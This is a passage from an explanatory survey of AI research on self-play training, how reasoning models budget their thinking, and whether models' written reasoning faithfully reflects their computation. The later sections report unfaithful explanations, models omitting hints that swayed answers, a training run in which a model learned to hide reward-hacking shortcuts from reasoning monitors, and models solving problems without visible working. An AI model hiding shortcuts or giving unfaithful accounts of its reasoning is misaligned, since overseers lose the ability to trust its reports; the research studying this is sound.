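*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. Roughly, related theorems must form a well-connected network, and the proposer must move through it at random. The number of theorems does not show whether any of them matter, so Chen and Li add a measure of diversity to steer the proposer away from artificial theorems.

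### Does each round add anything to learn?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a common explanation for these failures. Self-play improves a model, they argue, only if each round's tasks contain more learnable information than the last. To define this, they look for the model P, within a fixed limit on size and computation, that minimises

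(size of P) + (average of log 1/P(X)),

where X is the training data. The second term is the part of the data that P still cannot predict. The size of the best P is the learnable information, or epiplexity. A string of zeros has almost none, because a tiny model predicts it perfectly. Coin flips also have almost none, because no model predicts them at all.

The researchers estimate epiplexity from how much the loss on each piece of data falls during training. A word whose loss falls from 5 bits to 2 contributes 3 bits. A random symbol whose loss stays at 5 bits contributes nothing, however hard it is to predict.

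Liu and colleagues argue that a model can learn from tasks it sets itself, even though those tasks come from what it already contains, because some operations are much easier in one direction than the other. For example, a proposer can multiply 53 by 71 and set the task of factoring 3,763. The proposer already has the answer, but the solver has to find a method, which may be new to it. This works as long as the task is neither trivial nor too hard for the solver. They conclude that the proposer and the checker must improve along with the solver, that the model's capacity must grow, and that the loop must bring in outside information.

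Stated loosely, the position is nearly a truism, since no training helps unless there is something to learn. Measuring epiplexity makes the position testable, but the tests so far are small. When Liu and colleagues ran the type of self-play used in Absolute Zero, epiplexity fluctuated widely instead of rising, and the solver's ability declined. They did not show that a loop with steadily rising epiplexity avoids this decline. They also acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information can be useless for the task.

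### Bringing in documents and judges

Several methods get new information from documents. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer draws its tasks from a large collection of texts, and the system outperforms self-play without documents. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer and a judge both have access to a document when they write the task and the marking criteria, while the solver gets only the task and has to search for the information it needs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly relies on a search environment. These systems run out of material less quickly, but the material is still largely written by people.

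Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed collection of documents may not be enough, because the loop can keep generating the same kinds of question about it. They want the model to look for documents that match its current weaknesses. They admit this is difficult, because the model would have to identify gaps in its own knowledge.

Other methods improve the judge. Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so these systems usually score responses with a reward model, a network trained for that purpose. If this judge never changes, the solver eventually improves beyond the judge's ability to distinguish good responses from better ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge within the loop, on pairs of responses ranked by how the system produced them. The Solver's response should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer.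 A response that combines answers to smaller sub-questions should be better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt.

These assumptions were not always right. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside grader, rated the Solver's response better in 88% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It rated the combined response better in only 21% of pairs in the first round, over 50% in the fourth, and 70 to 80% later.

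J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same tests. The scores below are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Even the frozen judge produced more than half of the gain on open-ended tasks and about four fifths on the others. That judge was an existing reward model trained on preference data. J-Zero therefore needs no new data, but it starts with a good deal of outside judgement about what makes a response better.

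### Learning from programs alone

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two small networks with random parameters instead of a pretrained language model. One network, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. The other, the learner, trains to predict each next byte of the programs' output. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and any sequence of them runs without error.

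The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. A program could then earn a high reward by printing random bytes, much as curiosity rewards can fix an agent's attention on static. They instead reward programs that continue what the learner has recently been learning. For each program, the system calculates how the learner's parameters would need to change to predict the output better. It then compares this with how the parameters have actually changed since halfway through the training so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is

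|g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … |,

where g is the change that the program calls for and d is the recent change, one term per parameter. Suppose the learner has two parameters and only the first has moved, by 2, so d = (2, 0). A program with g = (1, 0) earns 2. One that the learner has mastered has g = (0, 0) and earns 0. So does one with g = (0, 3), which pulls in an unrelated direction, as random bytes often would.

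The generator had produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Picking programs at random would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce one.

The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of web text, images, speech, melodies and DNA all improved with more self-play. On text, ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the error above an estimated floor, compared with 10 to 20% in published studies of models trained on real data. However, the floor is higher for self-play. Such a learner can learn patterns like copying, repetition and nesting, but not facts like which words English has or what the capital of France is.

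Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on two fixed sources of artificial data. Those trained on randomly drawn programs progressed much more slowly than the self-play learner, so the generator's choices helped. Sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. Given several examples, the self-play learner could also reverse a string or add two numbers without further training.

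Self-play was also useful as preparation for ordinary training. After self-play, a learner needed 320 million bytes of audio to converge instead of 496 million, and 421 million bytes of images instead of 588 million. Its advantage in accuracy had shrunk by the end of training, and these savings don't count the self-play itself. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it remains unknown whether the method helps models of a useful size.

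### What people still fix

The proposers in these systems choose individual tasks, while people choose what a task can be and how to score it.

| System | Checker | Task format | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Questions about short programs | Tasks the solver seldom gets right |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Maths questions with one answer | Questions on which half the answers agree |
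| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | Formal theorems | Natural theorems related to a given list of problems |
| J-Zero | A reward model that keeps training | Written tasks of any kind | Tasks on which the solver's responses score badly |
| Self-play pretraining | The program's actual output | Programs in a tiny language | Agreement with recent learning |

Newer systems extend self-play to other subjects but keep this arrangement. *Spatial-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about three-dimensional scenes, uses a fixed geometric program as its checker. It also fixes the training budget in advance. In every round, each of two roles gets 5 training steps and the solver gets 15.

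A designer could hand over more of these choices, as J-Zero does with part of the checker, but would then need another standard to judge the result. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward formula after trying several and tuned the settings on real text and DNA, although the networks never trained on either. Chu and colleagues stopped training when the average score on standard benchmarks began to fall, and kept the version from just before the drop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes forecasting the decline from within the training loop by tracking how much the model still learns from its own outputs. A poorly chosen signal can mislead, as in R-Zero, where the repetition penalty improved while the questions became more alike.

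## How reasoning models decide how long to think

Designers of self-play systems usually fix the amount of training in advance. A trained reasoning model in use has to decide how long to think about each question, because each step takes time and money. It may miss an error by stopping just before it would have caught it, but thinking for too long wastes computation and may even replace a right answer with a wrong one.

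### The value of one more step

Decision theory has a rule for this. The value of a computation is

(expected value of the best choice after computing) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost of computing).

Suppose a program's best plan is worth 0.6. A check on a rival plan has a 0.2 chance of showing that the rival is worth 0.9, and otherwise puts the rival at 0.4. In the first case the program switches plans, and in the second it keeps the plan it has. The expected value after the check is

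0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

The check has an average gain of 0.06, so it is worth doing if the time it takes is worth less than that, even though it will change nothing four times out of five. If it could show at most that the rival is worth 0.55, it would have no value, because it could not change the choice.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of metareasoning on this rule around 1990 and used it to control the search for moves in the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats metareasoning as a decision problem in which the states are the program's beliefs and the actions are computations, each with a penalty. The program should stop computing when no computation has a positive value.

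### Why no program can follow the rule exactly

The rule needs numbers such as the 0.2 chance above, and working them out also takes computation. Deciding whether that computation is worthwhile takes more computation, and so on without end. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that deciding how to use limited resources also uses those resources.

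Russell and Wefald's shortcut was to assume that the program can do at most one more computation before it acts. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that this makes a program stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a choice. Suppose the rival plan is worth 1 if it passes two tests and 0 if it fails either, and each test is a coin flip. Passing the first test raises the rival's expected value from 0.25 to 0.5, still below 0.6. One test alone can't change the choice, so the shortcut says to stop. But a program that is ready to do both tests can expect

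0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70,

a gain of 0.1. It needs 1.5 tests on average, since the second matters only if the rival passes the first, so the plan pays if each test costs less than about 0.067.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the best possible policy does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.1 and each test costs 0.02, so the policy runs at most five tests on average. A single run can go far beyond the average if the evidence stays evenly balanced, so one very long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that the stopping rule is bad.

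Another approach is to judge whole programs instead of single computations. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe this idea, called bounded optimality, which defines the best program as the one that gets the best average results on a given machine. Searching for that program takes a lot of computation, but someone can do it in advance, and the program then follows rules that usually work. Successive halving is a hand-written rule of this kind. Training a reasoning model amounts to a search for better rules, but the search accounts for the computation the model uses only if the training reward does.

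### How a model acquires a thinking length

Early systems had a separate part that decided when to stop. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves let a network repeat its internal calculation before moving on to the next input. After each repetition the network produced a number between 0 and 1, and it stopped when the total came close to 1. If the numbers were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, it would stop after three repetitions. Training minimised the error plus a penalty for each repetition. A person had to set the size of that penalty, and the results were sensitive to it. In 2017 Jessica Hamrick and colleagues trained a controller to decide how many imagined trials to run before a simulated spaceship fired its engine. Each trial carried a penalty, and the controller learned to run more trials in harder situations.

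Current reasoning models usually have no separate part that decides how long to think. Thinking ends when the model produces a token that marks the end, which it selects in the same way as any other token. If longer chains of thought lead to correct answers more often, reinforcement learning makes the thinking longer, even though length itself is not rewarded.

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model little information about how much thinking to do. Suppose it answers a question correctly twice, once with 500 tokens of thinking and once with 8,000. Both attempts earn 1 point, so training does not favor the shorter one. As in self-play, the model learns nothing from a question that every attempt gets right, so it doesn't learn to think less on easy questions, where it could save the most tokens.

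A length penalty fills this gap. A simple version of the reward is

(1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − λ × (number of tokens).

With λ = 0.00001, the two attempts earn 0.995 and 0.92. Under this penalty, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. The penalty is the cost term in the value of computation, and the developers choose it. The signal is still crude, because a single number for thousands of tokens doesn't show which of them were wasted.

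*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to reason about sound with standard reinforcement learning gained no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning raised peak accuracy to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised it to 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

Developers can also set the length of the reasoning directly. A method called L1 trains a model to match a length given in the prompt. Another, s1, cuts off the reasoning at a limit, or adds the word "Wait" to keep the model going when it would otherwise stop. A hard limit can cut off the reasoning just before it reaches the answer.

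### Who sets the effort

Most companies now let users set how much a model thinks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, lists several examples. OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from "none" to "max", and the company bills thinking tokens as output. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, offer three levels and default to the highest. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, raising effort from 25 to 100 increases the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

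| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which levels exist, and the default | The company that provides the model |
| Which model handles a request | The company's router, if it has one |
| The effort level for a request | The user, or the developer of the app |
| The maximum number of tokens | The developer, within the company's limit |
| The actual length of the thinking | The model |

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) explains that Claude Haiku 5.5 has an adaptive mode in which the model chooses how much to reason, and that it may use no thinking tokens even with thinking switched on.

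A router is a program that picks a model for each request. GPT-5's router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. It has to estimate a problem's difficulty before anyone has tried to solve it, which is hard even for experts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relationship between experts' difficulty ratings for 500 programming tasks and the number of tokens eight models used on them. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

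### Long chains on easy questions

According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), models in the style of DeepSeek-R1 often write detailed reasoning even for "What is 2 + 3?" Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that on trivial problems reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much text as ordinary models, for a marginal gain. Irrelevant features of a question can also lengthen the thinking. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), overthinking rose almost in proportion to the number of options in a multiple-choice question, although most of the options were distractors.

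*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five models, 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had settled on its final answer. These figures overstate the waste, because the result of a check isn't available until the model has run it. A check can be worth running even if it would leave the answer unchanged four times out of five.

A fairer test is whether the later steps improve accuracy on average. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six open models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning, which averaged 8,281 tokens. Early steps improved accuracy more often than they reduced it. Later steps mostly changed nothing, and losses became more common relative to gains, so much of the late checking in these tests was not worth the extra computation.

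### Dropping a line of thought too soon

Models can also spend many tokens and still explore each idea too little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches from one line of thought to another. Wrong answers therefore had about 3.3 times the tokens but 5.2 times the switches, so each line of thought was roughly a third shorter. Hard questions could explain part of this, since they cause both errors and changes of approach. The comparison alone doesn't show that the model would have succeeded if it had persisted.

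Cutting tokens does not always reduce overthinking. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) studied agents that can either reason internally or act and see the result. OpenAI's o1 scored 35% higher for overthinking at low reasoning effort than at high effort.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that would be trivial without the distracting material in them. In one type, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

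The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked for different amounts of thinking, and they also collected five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. With both methods, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85 and 90% with long reasoning. When there were five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the amount of thinking. Confusion may therefore have caused its long answers, rather than the reverse. On logic puzzles, several models likewise did better when asked to think more, although their longer answers tended to be worse when length was not mentioned.

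Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. The risk seems to come from questions that include irrelevant information or have no answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gave models questions that could not be answered from the available information. The models recognised this in 77.1% of trials when they answered directly and in 62.1% at the longest reasoning setting. Accuracy hardly changed on similar questions that did have an answer.

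Newer models still vary widely in what they gain from extra effort. On the 200 questions in *CaveBench* (2026), which test physical reasoning about images, going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) with no thinking and nine at the highest effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle. Fable 5 gained nothing at 31 times the cost. The models had failed to extract the right details from the pictures, and more reasoning could not supply them.

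How much extra thinking helps also depends on the type of task. *GIM* (2026) found that moving from low to medium effort helped most on spatial problems and least on following constraints. If a model gets a question right half the time, the average gains would raise its chance to roughly 60% on a spatial problem and 54% on a constraint-following one.

Stronger models seem to be better at deciding where to think. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive visual puzzles at medium effort. The stronger models used relatively more of their tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks, without thinking more overall, while the weaker ones thought almost equally long about easy and hard tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models' token counts tend to rise with the time people need, after controlling for question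 length.

### Deadlines and remaining budgets

Thinking longest about the hardest cases works well until time runs out. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, for which they could calculate the best decision exactly. In a first test without deadlines, low-effort thinking reduced the average loss due to imperfect decisions from 0.268 to 0.057. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce it further.

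The researchers then took 1,200 answers that Haiku gave with 60 seconds available and worked out what would have happened with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. If an answer was late, the system rejected the sample. The late answers would have gained about 0.25 on average over rejection, compared with only 0.05 for those on time. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens would have gained 0.53, but all of them would have been late. Haiku had thought longest where thinking was most useful, so a short deadline would have discarded its best answers. This was not a failure to plan, because the prompt had specified a full minute. But in separate tests where the prompt gave the true deadline, short deadlines still removed nearly all the advantage of thinking.

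Simply telling an agent how much budget remains can help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a limit on tool calls and added a short note after each call with the number used and the number left. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts:

| Agent | Limit for each tool | Searches used | Accuracy | Cost per question |
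|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without the note | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the note | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The ordinary agent used only about 14 of its 100 allowed searches, often stopping because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck. With the note, the agent reached the same accuracy on a tenth of the budget and for 31% less money. The note contained no information about the question, so the improvement came from better use of the searches.

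Agents differ greatly in how well they keep to a requested working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times as long.

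Agents that work for the requested time don't always use it well. In 14 of the 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait. For all three agents, asking for the longest time produced a better score than asking for the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks. Fable stops when it considers a task finished, which often wastes less time but can lower its score. On one computer-use task, it stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour.

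### Forecasting the cost of a task

To budget its tokens, an agent needs to estimate how many the rest of the task will take. Bai and colleagues let eight models inspect a programming task and estimate the tokens they would need to solve it. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the estimate cost over twice as much as doing the task, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

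An agent's token use is hard to forecast because the agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If one step adds 5,000 tokens to the record and 40 more calls to the model follow, that step adds 200,000 tokens of reading, so a forecast must predict how many calls will follow. Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, since one run of an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same agent on the same task.

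In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models update their forecasts after each turn of a task. Each model had to either estimate a range for the resources it still needed or classify the task as impossible. One test was running a warehouse with limited money, time and storage space. In every test, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

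Time forecasts err in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks. Their training data includes information about how long such work takes people, but the models have no direct access to their own speed or to elapsed time. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task only twice.

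| Study | Quantity forecast | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens for programming tasks | Too low |
| Lin and colleagues | Remaining tokens, money, time or space | Too low; ranges contained the true value in 0 to 50% of cases |
| Garikaparthi | Seconds for short tasks | Too high, typically by 6.1 times for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes for agent tasks | Mostly too high; off by a typical factor of 2.6 to 3.8 |

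The three agents in the last row are the newest models in the table. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but it missed requested times by a factor of only 1.18. Keeping to a requested time is easier because the agent can check a clock while it works, whereas it has to make a forecast before starting.

An outside program can forecast an agent's token use better than the agent can. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a small statistical model on records of past runs. For GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, the model's forecasts before the run were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own. With updates during the run, the model's average error was 80,000 tokens and the agent's was 126,000. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the agent's 90% ranges contained the true total only 52.7% of the time, compared with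 82.0% for the model's.

### How far models have closed the gap

The best current models can vary the length of their reasoning with the difficulty of a question, within limits that people set, and one of them can keep to a schedule. They are still poor at predicting how much computation a task will take and at recognising when to give up. Even imperfect warnings of failure would be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model labels the task impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

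Training can improve these judgements if it includes records of actual costs. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy in predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for the remaining cost contained the true value 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after further training with reinforcement learning. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning but without the examples, it either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their score when they forecast costs on another. Much of what they had learned was therefore specific to the task.

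## Whether a model can explain its own computation

An agent that cannot predict what resources a task will use might still be able to explain that use afterwards, but it would need some access to its own computation. A model can lack that access even for a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

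The researchers also traced the computation inside the model and found no carrying. One path estimated the sum at about 92. A parallel path worked out only the last digit, using a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, which describe the schoolbook method, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters until its sums were right. Neither process rewards the model for describing the method it uses.

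### How far to trust the tracing

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for parts of the network, made of 30 million features. Many of these features correspond to one recognisable idea, such as "ends in 9", and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then drop the weak contributions. The resulting map of the computation is called an attribution graph.

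The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test its paths in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento. A similar test supports the table of last digits. The 6-and-9 feature also helped the model predict the year 1995 in a list of citations, and swapping in a 9-and-9 feature changed the prediction to 1998.

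The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it does not show why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* (2025), a round-up of research, also reports that attribution graphs work on several models but explain only a minority of prompts. A path confirmed by an intervention is good evidence that the model uses it, but failing to find a path is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't have one. The finding that Haiku never carries a digit is therefore less secure than the finding that it uses the table.

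Studies of other models also found methods of addition unlike the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. In Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a model adding 6 and 8 computes in parallel the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10 (0, 4 and 4), then combines them.

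### Plausible and faithful accounts

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is plausible because the method is sound and gives 95. But the account is unfaithful because the model got 95 in another way, which checking the arithmetic would not reveal.

Haiku wrote that account after it had answered. A reasoning model writes its steps before the answer, and each step becomes input for the next, so the steps can contribute to the answer. Whether they do varies, even within one model. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

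In a third case, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards and gave the cosine as 4/5, or 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's number, the written calculation changed to fit it. In the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

### Hint experiments

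Tracing is laborious, so most studies test faithfulness from the outside. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The score is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

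If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% when Anthropic ran the test in 2025, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The five types that added text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A looser method, which counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6%. The table shows eight of the models. Its last two columns come from a simple keyword search and are approximate.

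| Model | Faithful, strict judge | Faithful, looser method | Hint mentioned in reasoning | Hint mentioned in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
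| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Anthropic found, but this doesn't show that the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model. The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the looser method and seventh by the strict one.

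The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is larger than any of these differences. GPT-OSS-120B usually mentioned the hint in its reasoning but never in its answer, so a user who reads only the answer would not learn that the hint had influenced it.

Models acknowledged some influences more readily than others. The strict judge found an acknowledgement rate of 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those presented as the professor's opinion and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own earlier choice. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models treat helpful hints as ordinary information that needs no comment.

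Some answers switch by chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to report. Young's sixth type of hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, without adding text. It switched about 3% of answers, compared with 11% for the claim about an earlier choice. Chance could therefore explain a fair part of the lowest rate, but much less of the others.

A more basic objection is that a model can leave out the hint and still describe its reasoning correctly. The professor's opinion might bring to mind facts that favour C, from which the model then reasons to C. The written steps would be the ones that produced the answer, though they would not show why the model thought of those facts and not others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) examined whether this could happen when models switched their answers. Exame reports that, for some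 models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The hint test is therefore better at detecting omissions than false steps. Omissions can still matter a great deal to a supervisor, who may want to know that a hint decided the answer.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. Over the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

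The penalty acted on what the model wrote, while the reward for passing the test still acted on what it did. Suppose that passing earns 1 point, that an honest attempt passes half the time, that a shortcut always passes, and that mentioning a shortcut costs 0.6 points. The average rewards are then

- honest attempt: 0.5
- shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4
- shortcut, not mentioned: 1.

Without the penalty, a shortcut earns 1 point whether or not the model discloses it, so hiding it doesn't raise the score. The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than a disclosed shortcut, but an undisclosed shortcut scores higher than both.

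Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If shortcuts themselves increased by as much, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even as the model took more shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Both experiments were small and the penalised run did not produce a Google product, so the size of the effect in a leading model could be quite different.

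Google avoids using its reasoning monitors as a training signal for this reason, according to a report passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. But leaving the reasoning out of the training signal doesn't guarantee disclosure. In an experiment Young cites, reinforcement learning rewarded only the answers, and the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The July 2025 round-up describes a method that instead trains models to acknowledge shortcuts in their reasoning, which cut undetected shortcuts from 88% to 6%.

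### Problems too hard to solve silently

A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. A language model performs a fixed number of internal steps for each token, so in a long calculation where every step depends on the last, it has to write down its intermediate results and work from them. A model that writes irrelevant or misleading steps on such a problem will usually fail. The July 2025 round-up reports that monitoring the reasoning stays effective on tasks that need several real steps, and thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon performs worse on hard tasks when it hides its reasoning.

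However, models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition maths about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can solve a problem without written steps, any steps it does write may or may not show how it reached the answer.

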